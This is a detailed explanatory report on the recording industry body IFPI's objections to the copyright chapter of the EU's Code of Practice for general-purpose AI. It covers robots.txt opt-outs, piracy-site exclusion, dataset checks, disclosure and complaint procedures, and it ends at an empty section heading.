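# IFPI's criticism of the copyright chapter of the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

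## What did the copyright chapter have to settle, and how did IFPI take part?

IFPI, the International Federation of the Phonographic Industry, is the recording industry's worldwide trade body, with some 8,000 members. In 2024 and 2025 it took part in drafting the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (the Code), a voluntary document that AI companies can sign to show they meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model can do many kinds of task, and other firms can build it into their products. Under the Act, the company that places such a model on the EU market is its provider. IFPI and other rightsholder organisations, a coalition whose membership changed from text to text, objected to the second and third drafts of the Code's copyright chapter and then rejected the final version of 10 July 2025.

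Record companies care about AI training because training requires copying, and they sell permission to copy. In *Creating an Environment in which Music and Creators can thrive*, IFPI argues that developers need high-quality content as much as they need engineers and computing power. It says developers pay vast sums for engineers and computers, but many of them take recordings without asking or paying. Their models then produce music that, according to IFPI, competes with the originals. IFPI's *Music in the EU* (2026) reports that recorded music earned €6.0 billion in the EU in 2025, roughly two thirds of it from streaming. IFPI does not want training to stop. It reports growing trade in voluntary licences between music companies and AI developers, and says this market cannot work unless developers disclose what they have used.

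### The copyright rules and the AI Act

Two sets of rights cover a piece of recorded music. The songwriter has copyright in the song, and the record company has a separate right in the recording, which EU law calls a "related right". Both include the power to authorise or forbid copying. A developer who copies a recording to train a model therefore needs permission, unless a legal exception applies.

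The exception at issue is Article 4 of the DSM Directive, the EU's 2019 copyright directive (2019/790). It allows text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of digital content, and the copying involved. The European Copyright Society, a group of legal scholars, explains that the directive has two TDM exceptions (ECS, 2025). One covers scientific research, and Article 4 covers any other purpose, including commercial ones. Rightsholders can opt out only under Article 4.

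A developer can rely on Article 4 only if it has lawful access to the content and the rightsholder has not reserved the right to mine it. A recording copied from a pirate site falls outside the exception even if the record company reserved nothing. Article 4(3) requires the reservation, or opt-out, to be made expressly and "in an appropriate manner", and gives machine-readable means as the example for content that is publicly available online. If a label attaches such a reservation to a track on its own open website, a crawler (a program that collects web content automatically) can access the track lawfully but may not copy it for mining. If the label attaches nothing, the developer may copy the track for mining without asking or paying. Which statements a developer has to notice therefore matters a great deal to record companies.

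It is disputed whether Article 4 covers the training of generative models at all. The coalition left the question open in March 2025 by writing of the TDM exceptions "if they apply". The European Commission (2026) told Parliament in a July 2026 reply that the EU's Court of Justice would rule on the interpretation of Article 4 in case C-250/25, which was then pending.

The AI Act leaves these rules as they were and adds duties for providers. The negotiators put them in at a late stage, according to ECS, amid growing concern about what generative tools would do to creators' pay. There are two:

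- Article 53(1)(c) requires a provider to put in place a policy to comply with EU law on copyright and related rights. In particular the provider must identify and comply with reservations under Article 4(3), "including through state-of-the-art technologies".
- Article 53(1)(d) requires a provider to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises GPAI providers.

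A record company can sue over unlawful copying only if it knows the copying took place. The summary is supposed to help it find out, and the policy is supposed to prevent such copying. IFPI also considers it important that these duties apply to any model on the EU market, wherever the developer trained it. This should keep companies from gaining an advantage by training in countries with lower copyright standards.

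The copyright chapter of the Code concerns only the policy. The AI Office drew up the training summary template "in parallel and independently from the Code" (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). The two are easy to confuse because the coalition usually complained about both in the same letter.

Article 53(1)(c) is a single sentence that leaves most practical questions open, including which machine-readable signals a crawler must obey, what a provider must do to be sure of lawful access, how much it must check datasets it gets from others, and whether the duty extends to what the finished model produces. The final version of the chapter has five measures: a written copyright policy (1.1), lawful access when crawling (1.2), rights reservations (1.3), infringing outputs (1.4), and a contact point for complaints (1.5). The drafters could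 have made each measure strict or lenient. Marcelin and Apraxine (2025), in *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a research note for the European Parliament, observe that rightsholders wanted strict technical measures and providers wanted more freedom, and that the law was uncertain enough for the Code to accommodate either.

### What signing the Code does

Signing the Code is voluntary. Under the AI Act, a provider can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, and one that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Signing therefore simplifies a provider's dealings with the regulator, but as Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) points out, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act.

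Independent experts wrote the text, but it needed official approval to be of any use. The AI Office and the AI Board, which has one representative from each member state, had to assess whether it was adequate, and they published a favourable assessment on 1 August 2025. The Commission may also give the Code general validity in the EU through an implementing act, though Marcelin and Apraxine note that a committee of national experts could block this.

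The Code does not change copyright law. Courts apply the DSM Directive and the national laws that implement it to decide whether a developer infringed a record company's rights, and a developer who has followed every measure in the Code can still lose. The coalition accepted this in a letter to member states' ambassadors, available as CEPIC's *EU AI Act* on the website of a picture agencies' association, which said that the Code "does not change the law per se". But it feared that courts would use the Code to interpret the law, so that signatories would in effect help to define compliance. That fear is reasonable because the Code has official approval, though it remains a prediction about how judges will behave. Officials sometimes blur the distinction between the Code and legislation. The European Parliament (2026), in its resolution on copyright and generative AI, describes the copyright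 chapter as "in force from 2 August 2025", a phrase more usual for legislation. The AI Act's own duties for GPAI providers began to apply on that date.

### The drafting

The AI Office organised the work and appointed the experts who chaired the four working groups. There were 13 experts, according to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority. One group covered both transparency and copyright. Two law professors led its copyright work, Alexander Peukert of Frankfurt as co-chair and Céline Castets-Renard of Ottawa as vice-chair.

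Nearly 1,000 participants attended the opening plenary on 30 September 2024, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission also gave a figure of around 1,000 in its later notices, although Marcelin and Apraxine cite a Commission count of nearly 1,400 for the first round. With so many participants, no single trade body could expect to negotiate the wording. Participants sent in written comments and spoke at working group meetings, where the chairs also took polls. Providers also had their own series of workshops with the chairs, the first on 23 October 2024, before there was a public draft. The Commission's notices on the second and third drafts mention no equivalent for rightsholders, though the chairs planned additional workshops for civil society and downstream industry in the last round.

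The timetable was tight:

- The first draft came out on 14 November 2024. Participants had two weeks to comment, until 28 November, and the chairs received 354 written submissions, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024).
- The second draft followed on 19 December 2024, with comments due by 15 January 2025 and a working group meeting on copyright on 17 January.
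- The third draft appeared on 11 March 2025, about three weeks later than planned. The deadline for comments was 30 March.
- The AI Act required the Code to be ready by 2 May 2025. The drafters missed that date, and the final text came out on 10 July.

The law firm Slaughter and May writes in *Mining the copyright chapter of the GPAI Code* that the delay was partly because it was difficult to make both AI developers and the creative industries comfortable with the copyright provisions.

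### IFPI's interventions

IFPI was active on the AI Act before drafting of the Code began. On 1 February 2024 it co-signed and published *EU AI Act Joint statement from European creators and rightsholders* (2024) on behalf of more than 200 organisations. Five other joint texts concern the Code or the duties it is based on. The numbers below come from the signatory lists.

| Date | Subject | Addressed to | Signatories |
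|---|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2024 | Implementation of the AI Act | Members of the European Parliament, the incoming Commission, member states | 24 |
| 27 January 2025 | Second draft | Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen | 16 |
| 28 March 2025 | Third draft | No named addressee (public statement) | 38 or 39 |
| Undated, between the third draft and the final text | Copyright section and training summary template | Member states' ambassadors to the EU | 37 |
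| 30 July 2025 | Final Code, guidelines and template | Public statement, with appeals to the Commission, Parliament and member states | 40 |

The October letter is often dated 30 October, when IFPI's *Joint letter from creators and rightholders* (2024) announced it, but the full text is dated 29 October in *Joint letter of creators and rightholders organisations* (2024), published by IMPALA, the association of Europe's independent music companies. The coalition complained that generative AI companies were taking its members' content "on an industrial scale", and it asked the institutions to make both Article 53 duties "meaningful". The letter did not mention the Code. It praised the AI Act as a pioneering model, and the coalition continued to defend the Act, so its later hostility was to how the Commission and the experts implemented it.

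In January the coalition wrote that it had engaged constructively in the consultation on the first draft, and in March it said it had sent substantive comments on the earlier drafts. IFPI does not appear to have published a submission of its own on any draft. Its contribution may well be among the 354 the chairs received, but its requests are not on the public record.

On 27 January 2025, twelve days after the deadline for comments on the second draft and ten days after the copyright meeting, the coalition bypassed the drafters and wrote to Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technological sovereignty, security and democracy. The full text is in IMPALA's *Coalition of rightholder organisations share serious concerns about the 2nd draft* (2025). The signatories objected, among other things, to the preference for one opt-out tool and to the phrase "reasonable and proportionate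 efforts" for what they considered firm legal duties. Kroet counted 15 organisations behind the letter in the Euronews article *Generative AI code contradicts copyright law, industry says*, but the list has 16. The error probably comes from News Media Europe's *Rightsholders warn Commission about AI Code of Practice (CoP)* (2025), in which that signatory referred to itself and 15 others. All 16 had also signed in October. The eight October signatories that dropped out included the performers' and featured artists' organisations, the composers' alliance and the journalists' federation, leaving mostly producers and publishers.

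Those eight also signed the statement of 28 March 2025, two days before the last deadline for comments, along with many new signatories. The list in IMPALA's *Joint statement by a coalition of authors, performers and other rightsholders* (2025) has 38 signatories. European Visual Artists' copy, under the same title, has 39 because it adds the European Illustrators Forum. The coalition declared that it would rather have no Code than the third draft. It softened this position in the letter to the ambassadors, where it proposed temporarily removing the copyright section so that the rest of the Code could go ahead by August. Writing to the ambassadors made sense because the member states had seats on the AI Board, which had to assess the final text. The drafters kept the section, and the coalition rejected the result on 30 July.

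Because all these texts are joint, they are weak evidence of what IFPI in particular thinks. IFPI signed every one of them and announced the October, January and March texts on its own website, so it is fair to say that it endorsed the contents. But the texts do not show that a given argument came from IFPI, or that IFPI cared about it as much as the book publishers or the photographers did. Record companies and performers' unions negotiate pay against each other, and a text that both can sign will leave out whatever divides them. Some other signatories also commented separately. IMPALA's executive chair, Helen Smith, gave a quotation for the March statement, and News Media Europe published its own criticism of the second draft. IFPI's notices mostly summarise the joint text, but one differs slightly. In *Coalition of EU Creators and Rightsholders Raises Serious Concerns* (2025), IFPI wrote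 that the third draft, unless improved, "could not be approved", where the coalition had written that it "should not be".

The coalition made the detailed objections to the drafts. When IFPI speaks alone, it tends to discuss the AI Act more than the Code. In *Music in the EU 2025* (2025) its chief executive, Victoria Oakley, asked the Commission to ensure "truly meaningful compliance with the AI Act". A year later IFPI listed the Code among the tools the EU has made for AI providers, without criticizing it in that passage, and called for effective application of the duties behind it.

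## Why did IFPI object to the way the Code handles opt-outs?

IFPI and its allies objected that the drafts tied opt-outs to robots.txt, which only a website's operator can use. Record companies often need to opt out recordings on websites they do not run. The final text partly met the objection, but it left the choice of other tools to an EU process that does not appear to have produced an agreed list by October 2026.

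### What robots.txt can and cannot do

robots.txt is a text file on a website that tells crawlers which pages they may fetch. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, made it a standard in 2022. Quinn (2025), in slides for IPTC, the standards body for news and photo metadata, describes it as the most common way to opt out. The operator names a crawler and allows or disallows it, so a site that wants to keep AI companies out has to list each of their crawlers separately. A wildcard rule covers every crawler at once, but it also turns away search engines unless the operator makes exceptions for them.

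The bigger problem for a record company is that robots.txt applies to a website, not to a recording. Suppose a label reserves its rights and blocks AI crawlers on its own site, but has let a music magazine put one of its tracks online. If the magazine's robots.txt allows every crawler, the label cannot edit that file, and the rule on the label's site does not cover the magazine's copy. If a fan downloads the track and posts it on a forum, the forum's robots.txt applies to that copy.

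A crawler can also ignore the file, and many publishers report that some AI crawlers do, according to IPTC's *Generative AI Opt Out Best Practices* (2025). IPTC suggests blocking known crawlers at the server so that they never receive the content, but again, only the site's operator can do that.

### How record companies reserve their rights

Record companies have published reservations in ordinary prose. IFPI's *Reservations of Rights* web page links to rightsholders' declarations under Article 4 of the DSM Directive and any other applicable law. IFPI distinguishes specific reservations from general ones, which apply across all rights and uses, including the use of recordings by AI platforms. It adds that the list is incomplete and that the linked declarations do not affect reservations made by other means.

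The large companies have published declarations of this kind. Universal Music Group's *Reservation of Rights* covers everything the company owns or controls, "now or in the future", and says that people can identify this content "through publicly available means". Sony Music's *AI Usage Terms* (2024) cover the content on its own sites, as well as content elsewhere if Sony has notified the user of it, if people can identify it by public means, or if it appears in databases such as IFPI's. Sony also sent letters to hundreds of technology companies, according to Music Week's *Sony Music puts hundreds of tech firms on notice*. Smaller companies have copied the approach. Merlin's *Policy on AI* forbids the use of its member labels' works for AI "from any location" without a licence, and IMPALA's *AI make sure your rights are reserved* offers independent labels a draft text to paste onto their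 websites.

These notices apply to the repertoire wherever it appears, which robots.txt cannot do, but they are hard for a crawler to follow. On the magazine's site, it would have to work out that the track belongs to the label, find the label's notice on a different site, and interpret the legal prose. It is unsettled whether such a notice reserves rights "in an appropriate manner", as Article 4(3) requires. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) leaves the meaning of that provision to the Court of Justice.

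### The coalition's argument against the third draft

The coalition reasoned that neither the DSM Directive nor the AI Act limits the technologies rightsholders may use to opt out, so a code that favours one technology narrows their right. In its January 2025 letter on the second draft, it complained that the text favoured blocking crawlers one by one over attaching reservations to content. It asked the drafters to leave robots.txt out, or at least to make clear that it was only one possible tool. In its March statement on the third draft (quoted here from European Visual Artists' copy), the coalition wrote that robots.txt was still "the only method GPAI providers must recognise and respond to" and that other methods were "ignored or treated as optional, in direct contradiction with EU law".

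The first half of that complaint is close to the text. In *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Measure I.2.3, drafted by Peukert and Castets-Renard, committed signatories to use crawlers that follow robots.txt. For other machine-readable protocols, such as metadata in a file, they only had to make "best efforts". That is more than "optional", but it applied to few protocols. A protocol had to come out of a cross-industry standard-setting process, or else be state-of-the-art, widely adopted by rightsholders and generally agreed in talks at EU level, which had not begun. A signatory's crawler could therefore have fetched the label's track from the magazine's site without breaching the measure, whatever the label had written on its own website.

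IFPI's claim of a "direct contradiction with EU law" is harder to defend. The measure's second paragraph left rightsholders free to reserve their rights "in any appropriate manner", and the Code does not change copyright law. A court could therefore still have accepted the label's notice as a valid reservation.

The coalition has a better argument under the AI Act. The policy required by Article 53(1)(c) has to cover every reservation under Article 4(3) of the Copyright Directive, not only those in robots.txt. A provider that obeyed robots.txt and little else could have cited the Code as evidence that its policy was good enough. The label would still have had its right, but it would have had to discover the copying and sue to enforce it.

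According to COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the chair insisted throughout the drafting that the Code could require a firm commitment only to robots.txt, because it was the only international standard available. For other opt-out signals, he argued, the Code could require only best efforts. This argument has some merit, since a company can hardly promise to obey a signal that nobody has specified, but it does not explain why the commitment should stay weak after someone has specified one.

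COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for users' rights and the public domain, made roughly that point. It had no licensing revenue to protect and usually wants broader copyright exceptions than record companies do, but here it sided with the rightsholders. It wanted a full commitment to every standardised machine-readable protocol that might emerge, and it considered robots.txt unsuitable, particularly for music and audiovisual material distributed through third-party platforms.

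### What the final text changed

The drafters conceded the main point. The table compares the March 2025 draft with final Measure 1.3, which the Commission reprinted in a later questionnaire. *Stakeholder’s consultation and call for expression of interest* (2026) is the copy of that questionnaire completed by Open Future, a think tank that works on copyright and AI.

| Point | Third draft, Measure I.2.3 | Final text, Measure 1.3 |
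|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Signatories' crawlers follow it | Same |
| Later versions of robots.txt | Any later IETF version | Only versions that the IETF shows to be workable for AI providers and content providers |
| Other machine-readable protocols | "Best efforts" to identify and comply | Full commitment to identify and comply |
| Which other protocols count | Results of a cross-industry standard-setting process, or state-of-the-art, widely adopted and generally agreed protocols | Standards from an international or European standards organisation, or protocols that are state-of-the-art, technically implementable, widely adopted and generally agreed |
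| Legal right to reserve in other ways | Unaffected | Unaffected |

COMMUNIA wrote that the experts had "finally answered our calls", but the change helps a label only when a suitable protocol qualifies. In July 2025, a signatory's crawler could still take the track from the magazine's site if the site's robots.txt allowed it. If an opt-out embedded in audio files later qualified, the crawler would have to check the track for it and obey it.

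The drafters also made some changes in the other direction. In the third draft, the measure was meant "to ensure" that signatories comply with reservations, but in the final text it is meant "to help ensure" this. They also tightened the conditions for new versions of robots.txt. They kept the condition that a protocol be widely adopted, which may be the most difficult one for rightsholders. Crawlers may ignore a protocol that has no standards body behind it until enough labels adopt it, and a label gains little by adopting it while crawlers ignore it.

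### The search for an agreed list

The Commission began the EU-level process on 1 December 2025 with a consultation on protocols other than robots.txt. It planned to draft an assessment from the answers, discuss it at two workshops, and then publish a list of generally agreed protocols. SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* (2025) reports that the Commission promised to review the list at least every two years, and that both signatories and other providers would have to respect the listed protocols. The Commission extended the consultation deadline from 9 January 2026 to 23 January, according to CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols*.

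The questionnaire covered seven protocols from a 2025 study by the EU Intellectual Property Office. Two published responses indicate how little these protocols had been adopted. One is from Open Future, and the other is *TDM opt-out solutions* (2026) by Bitkom, a German digital industry association with more than 2,300 member companies.

| Protocol | How it carries the opt-out | Open Future's assessment | Bitkom's assessment |
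|---|---|---|---|
| TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) | A signal set for a website | Clear legal basis in Article 4(3), limited detail, used mainly by some news publishers | Under 3% reported use, not a formal standard |
| C2PA TDM assertions | Metadata inside a file | Mature, but platforms can strip it out | Fewer than 50 signed images |
| ai.txt | A file on a website | No sign of active maintenance | Adds nothing to robots.txt |
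| Do Not Train registry | A central database | Several million early entries, now offline | No check on who owns the content |
| JPEG Trust | Metadata inside an image | No assessment | Still in development, images only |
| TDM.ai | A code computed from the content | Strong concept, not yet in use | Prone to false matches |
| Open Rights Data Exchange | Rights declarations using a blockchain | No assessment | Untested, no users |

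Bitkom rejected all seven protocols, but its evidence calls for some caution. It said its members had experience with every one, including two that it describes as undeployed, and it gives no source for its usage figures. However, Open Future, which favours machine-readable opt-outs, also found that the protocols still running had limited use at best.

Most of the candidate protocols would also do little for the label with a track on the magazine's site. The magazine would have to adopt TDMRep or ai.txt, as with robots.txt. Metadata in the file would stay with the track unless a platform removed it. AEPO-ARTIS, which represents performers' collecting societies and signed the March 2025 statement, criticised the consultation on these grounds. It pointed out that a performer on a recording controls neither the website nor the file, and some producers are in the same position. It wanted the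 Commission to ask whether such people could use a protocol before asking whether the protocol was technically feasible.

CEPIC's *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We* describes the outcome of the consultation as "strong disagreement". The first workshop took place on 2 June 2026, and the Commission had published a summary report by 10 June, according to CEPIC's *European Commission Publishes Summary Report Following TDM Opt-Out Protocol Workshop* (2026). CEPIC (2026) then asked the AI Office to recognise IPTC metadata, which picture agencies have used for more than 20 years, alongside the shortlisted solutions. The request is reasonable for photographers' agencies to make, but it would add another signal for crawlers to read and would not help sound recordings.

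The technology industry wants a much shorter list. Disruptive Competition Project's *Copyright & AI* (2026), published in September by a project of the trade association CCIA, argues that only robots.txt is mature enough. It concentrates on two candidates that it says interest the Commission most: TDMRep, and a protocol from the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) that adds rights statements to C2PA metadata. It makes several objections:

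- A site could exclude all mining through TDMRep while admitting OpenAI's crawler in robots.txt, and the crawler would not know which instruction to follow.
- TDMRep lets publishers attach terms such as a duty to pay, which crawlers cannot turn into actions at web scale.
- C2PA metadata records where a file came from and how someone edited it, which does not establish who owns the copyright.
- Web platforms routinely strip metadata when they compress files, and anyone can alter what remains.

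The first and last of these are real engineering problems. The point about ownership is weaker, because robots.txt does not establish ownership either. It records the wishes of whoever runs the site, who may have no rights in the music there. The industry would rather improve robots.txt through the IETF's working group on AI preferences, which is developing a common vocabulary for more detailed instructions. Such a vocabulary could let the magazine admit search engines and refuse AI training on the same page, but the decision would still belong to the magazine.

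The Disruptive Competition Project also complains that the Commission kept technology trade associations out of the workshops. The questionnaire partly supports this, because its list of eligible participants includes rightsholder associations but no technology company associations. But under the same questionnaire, every provider that had signed the Code was invited by default, so AI developers could attend themselves.

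According to the same article, disagreement at the June workshop led the Commission to delay the second one. No final list appears to have been published since. On 19 October 2026, *Key Issues* (2026), a submission by the open-licensing organisation Creative Commons, still recorded "No agreed standard" for opt-outs. Until there is a list, signatories have a firm commitment to follow robots.txt but only a conditional commitment to follow other protocols, which have yet to be agreed.

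### The registry study

The Commission has also looked at an approach that does not depend on the website. It commissioned a year-long study of an EU opt-out registry based on digital fingerprints, which are codes that software computes from a file's content. Out-Law News' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study* reports that the researchers used interviews, a survey, a workshop and desk research. They found existing opt-outs "frequently fragmented, unevenly implemented and, in many cases, insufficiently effective in practice". They concluded that an EU registry could be useful alongside the existing methods.

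Under the procedure described in Kluwer Copyright Blog's *TDM registry*, the label would compute a fingerprint for its track using the International Standard Content Code (ISCC) and record its opt-out in the registry. A developer that obtained the track from the magazine's site would compute the fingerprint again and check it against the registry. The match would not depend on the file name, the metadata or the site's robots.txt. If the label changed its mind, it could update one entry and the new instruction would apply to every copy. The record could also include the ISRC, the recording industry's existing identifier.

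This would deal with the problem that robots.txt leaves open, but the developer has to obtain the file before it can compute the fingerprint, so the check may come after a first copy. The study also describes a separate filter that would exclude whole websites before crawling, but that filter again works by location. Nor would the registry decide who owns a recording. Bitkom argues that even a modest error rate would produce huge numbers of false matches and misses across the web, but the Kluwer post describes ISCC as robust to compression, cropping and minor edits. Neither gives a measured error rate, so it is hard to say who is right.

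Rightsholders disagree about a registry. AEPO-ARTIS wants one, provided that performers, authors and producers can all use it. The independent music publishers' forum IMPF, which signed both the January and March 2025 texts, opposes the idea. Its *Ethical Guidelines on GenAI* (2025) opposed spending any money or time on a central repository, and its *Submission to Targeted Consultation on Copyright in the DSM* (2026) asked the Commission to reject opt-out registries. CISAC, the confederation of authors' societies and another March signatory, said a registry would add "administrative and bureaucratic hurdles to an already imperfect procedure".

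That quotation comes from Open Future's *Squaring the Copyright and AI Circle* (2026), an analysis of 432 responses to a separate Commission call for evidence on copyright legislation, which closed in June 2026. Open Future counted 151 submissions, from all sides, that described opt-out signalling as broken. Far fewer endorsed any particular remedy, with 34 supporting robots.txt, 14 TDMRep and 13 the IETF's work on AI preferences. A language model did most of the coding of the responses, and Open Future advises readers to treat the counts as orders of magnitude. The rightsholders were thus much more united against robots.txt in 2025 than they have since been on what should supplement it.

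IFPI does not appear to have published a response to the consultation on protocols or to the registry study. Open Future's analysis places IFPI among the international bodies that stay within the existing opt-out system, while 72 submissions called for removing generative AI training from the exception altogether. The analysis does not report which protocol IFPI would accept or whether IFPI would support a registry.

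## Why did IFPI say the other measures would not secure compliance?

The coalition's remaining objections were mostly about how much the Code required of providers. In its March 2025 statement, the coalition complained that the third draft required "reasonable efforts" in several places where copyright law sets firm conditions. The final text is stricter than that draft on piracy websites and complaints, and it restores a duty to publish information about opt-outs. It is weaker on third-party datasets because the drafters removed the measure covering them.

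Officials have said little in reply to these objections. The Commission said only that the Code was a compromise and that it would review the final draft before deciding whether to approve it, as Meyer reported in *Publishers, journalists, and film producers attack ‘fundamentally flawed’ plan* (2025). Much of the evidence on the drafters' reasons comes from accounts of the working group meetings by participants who had their own objections.

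### Lawful access

Lawful access is a condition of the TDM exception, but the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (December 2024) asked signatories only to make "reasonable and proportionate efforts to ensure that they have lawful access". The coalition objected in its January letter that the DSM Directive requires lawful access outright. On that reading, a provider that tries but fails to get lawful access cannot use the exception.

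According to COMMUNIA's *2nd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), many rightsholders, providers and civil society organisations at the working group meeting questioned whether the duty to "ensure" lawful access matched the directive, but for opposite reasons. Rightsholders thought it lowered their protection, while COMMUNIA thought it might raise it. The directive refers to "lawfully accessible" works, and a developer can arguably meet that condition just by not using illegal means, whereas ensuring lawful access means checking in advance.

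In the third draft, Peukert and Castets-Renard replaced the general standard with two specific commitments. Signatories would not circumvent paywalls or other technical barriers, and would make "reasonable efforts" to keep their crawlers away from piracy domains. To count as a piracy domain, a site had to infringe on a commercial scale and have no substantial legitimate uses, and a court or public authority in the European Economic Area had to have recognised it as such.

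The coalition argued that providers could now satisfy the lawful access condition by respecting technical barriers and trying to avoid a "narrow and incomplete set of piracy sites". It added that the measure did not reflect how people really distribute pirated content. The statement gives no examples, but two other critics do:

- The Swedish rights alliance Rättighetsalliansen pointed out that court proceedings are slow and pirate services numerous. In *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft*, it warned that AI companies could scrape every pirate site that no court or authority had yet dealt with.
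- COMMUNIA's *Is web scraping the only copyright concern for AI?* (2025) noted that the measure covered only web crawling. It would not have applied to Meta's downloading of large book collections, many of them pirated, through the file-sharing system BitTorrent.

The think tank Bruegel (2025), by contrast, thought the draft was still "unnecessarily restrictive on copyright", though it agreed that developers should train only on lawfully accessible content.

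In the final wording of Measure 1.2 (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter*), signatories commit "to exclude" recognised infringing websites from their crawling, rather than only to make efforts to do so. The sites must infringe "persistently and repeatedly" on a commercial scale, but they no longer have to lack legitimate uses, so a site with some lawful content can qualify. An EU website is to link to the official lists of these sites.

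This addresses the complaint about effort but not the one about coverage. Suppose a new pirate site posts a label's album in January, and a court first recognises the site as infringing in October. A signatory whose crawler copies the album from the site in June has complied with Measure 1.2, because only the site's status "at the time of web-crawling" matters. The copying still falls outside the TDM exception, and the label can still sue.

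One practical reason to rely on official lists is that a provider can easily program a crawler to avoid listed sites, but not to judge whether an unlisted site infringes. The second draft instead asked for "reasonable and proportionate measures" to exclude "widely known" piracy websites and used official lists only as guidance. That duty was less strict, but it could cover notorious sites before a court had ruled against them.

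### Datasets from third parties

The second draft also covered datasets that signatories acquired from third parties. For a private dataset, signatories committed to making reasonable and proportionate efforts to get assurances about its copyright status and lawful access, and to examine whether those assurances were plausible. Where assurances were insufficient, particularly for public datasets, they would assess the dataset from its description and random samples, but would not have to check every work.

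The coalition's January letter warned that this could let providers escape liability by relying on "flimsy warranties" from dataset compilers, who might be in countries where enforcing EU rules is difficult or impossible. Technology associations also objected to the measure, arguing that the Code should clarify existing obligations and not add new ones such as dataset checks, according to *The copyright trap*, an article by Culture Action Europe, a network of cultural organisations. COMMUNIA, in its survey response *WG 1* (2025), was content with the separate treatment of private and public datasets.

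The third draft reduced the check to whether the crawlers that had collected the material followed robots.txt. Under Measure I.2.4, signatories would make reasonable efforts to find this out, for example by reading the supplier's website. The measure did not specify what a signatory should do if the crawlers had not followed robots.txt. The coalition said this would "risk guiding GPAI providers towards copyright infringements".

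The legal part of the coalition's argument is weak because neither draft could have excused an infringement. But a supplier's assurance might have satisfied the AI Office that the provider had an adequate policy. The March version would also have given a label very little information, because a crawler can follow robots.txt and still collect a pirated recording, or one that the label has opted out by other means.

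The drafters then deleted the measure. According to COMMUNIA, the Chair said at the last plenary that they were considering this because all categories of stakeholders had criticised the measure. The coalition had wanted stricter checks, but the deletion gave the technology associations what they had asked for, which was no checks. Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* reports that lawyers at William Fry said the deletion could let unlawful content enter training data undetected.

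Measures 1.2 and 1.3 still cover crawlers that others run on a signatory's behalf, so a signatory cannot avoid these measures by hiring a contractor. Measure 1.3 also states that copyright law continues to apply to content that third parties scraped and signatories used. That protects a label's right to sue, but no measure requires a signatory to examine a finished dataset before training on it.

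### Disclosure

The second draft committed signatories to publish a summary of their copyright policy and information on how they complied with opt-outs, including at least the names of their crawlers and the relevant robots.txt features. Labels need those names to block the crawlers in robots.txt.

The third draft only encouraged signatories to publish the summary. They also had to take "reasonable measures" to enable affected rightsholders to obtain the information about opt-outs, but the draft gave publication only as an example. The coalition said that the draft "removes entirely the requirements to demonstrate transparency" on this point. That is an overstatement, because signatories still had to make the information obtainable, though they could have done so by answering individual requests without publishing anything.

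The drafters' introductory note to the third draft does not explain the change. COMMUNIA's *3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) attributes it to resistance from AI companies. The AI Act requires only one public disclosure in this area, the training summary. COMMUNIA thought the Code could add others if they helped to apply the Act, and the first two drafts had added some. But it recognised that a voluntary code can go only as far as providers will accept.

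The final text restored part of what the third draft had removed. Measure 1.3 now commits signatories to "making public" information about their crawlers and their handling of opt-outs, and to offering rightsholders automatic notice of updates, for example through a web feed. This wording contradicts COMMUNIA's claim that the final version dropped all public disclosure commitments. Slaughter and May also list publication among the commitments.

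The AI Office has since discussed the duty with signatories. It was the copyright topic at the fourth meeting of the signatories' taskforce, on 17 July 2026, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. CADE's account does not include the number of signatories that publish the information.

The requirement to publish a summary of the copyright policy did not return. Measure 1.1 requires a signatory to write its policy in a single document and assign responsibility for it, but only encourages it to publish a summary. A record label can therefore learn which crawlers a signatory uses and which opt-outs it obeys, but might not learn how it avoids pirate sites. COMMUNIA had wanted signatories to publish the list of sites they exclude.

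The chapter also does not require signatories to keep full records of their training data. During the second round, rightsholders had asked how a provider could comply without such records. Culture Action Europe reports that the Chair conceded that strict retention was challenging and said the emphasis should be on preventing unlawful use from the start. It adds that nobody answered the question of what happens if a provider infringes anyway.

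### Complaints

The coalition objected that the complaints procedure in the third draft allowed complaints only about breaches of the Code and did not require the provider to act on them. It called the procedure "an empty gesture rather than a meaningful enforcement tool".

Both points are accurate. Under the second draft, a rightsholder could complain about the unauthorised use of its specific works for training, and larger signatories had to have an internal process for handling complaints. Under the third draft, complaints were instead about "the non-compliance of Signatories with their commitments". Signatories could refuse to act on complaints that were manifestly unfounded or excessive, but the draft did not expressly require them to act on the others.

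The final text fixes the second problem. Under Measure 1.5, signatories must act on complaints "in a diligent, non-arbitrary manner and within a reasonable time". They may decline if a complaint is manifestly unfounded or if they have already answered an identical one from the same rightsholder. The final text also drops the earlier exception for "excessive" complaints. This may help an organisation such as IFPI if it needs to file many complaints about different recordings.

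The first problem remains, and the deletion of the dataset measure makes it worse. If a signatory trained on a label's recordings using a dataset bought from another company, it may have infringed the label's rights without breaching any measure in the chapter. Measure 1.5 would then not oblige the signatory to deal with the label's complaint, and the label would have to negotiate or sue.

Complaints must also be "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated", which is difficult for a label that cannot see the training data. The measure sets no fixed deadline and requires no remedy, such as removing a recording from future training, so a provider could comply with a diligent reply that rejects the complaint.

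### Small companies

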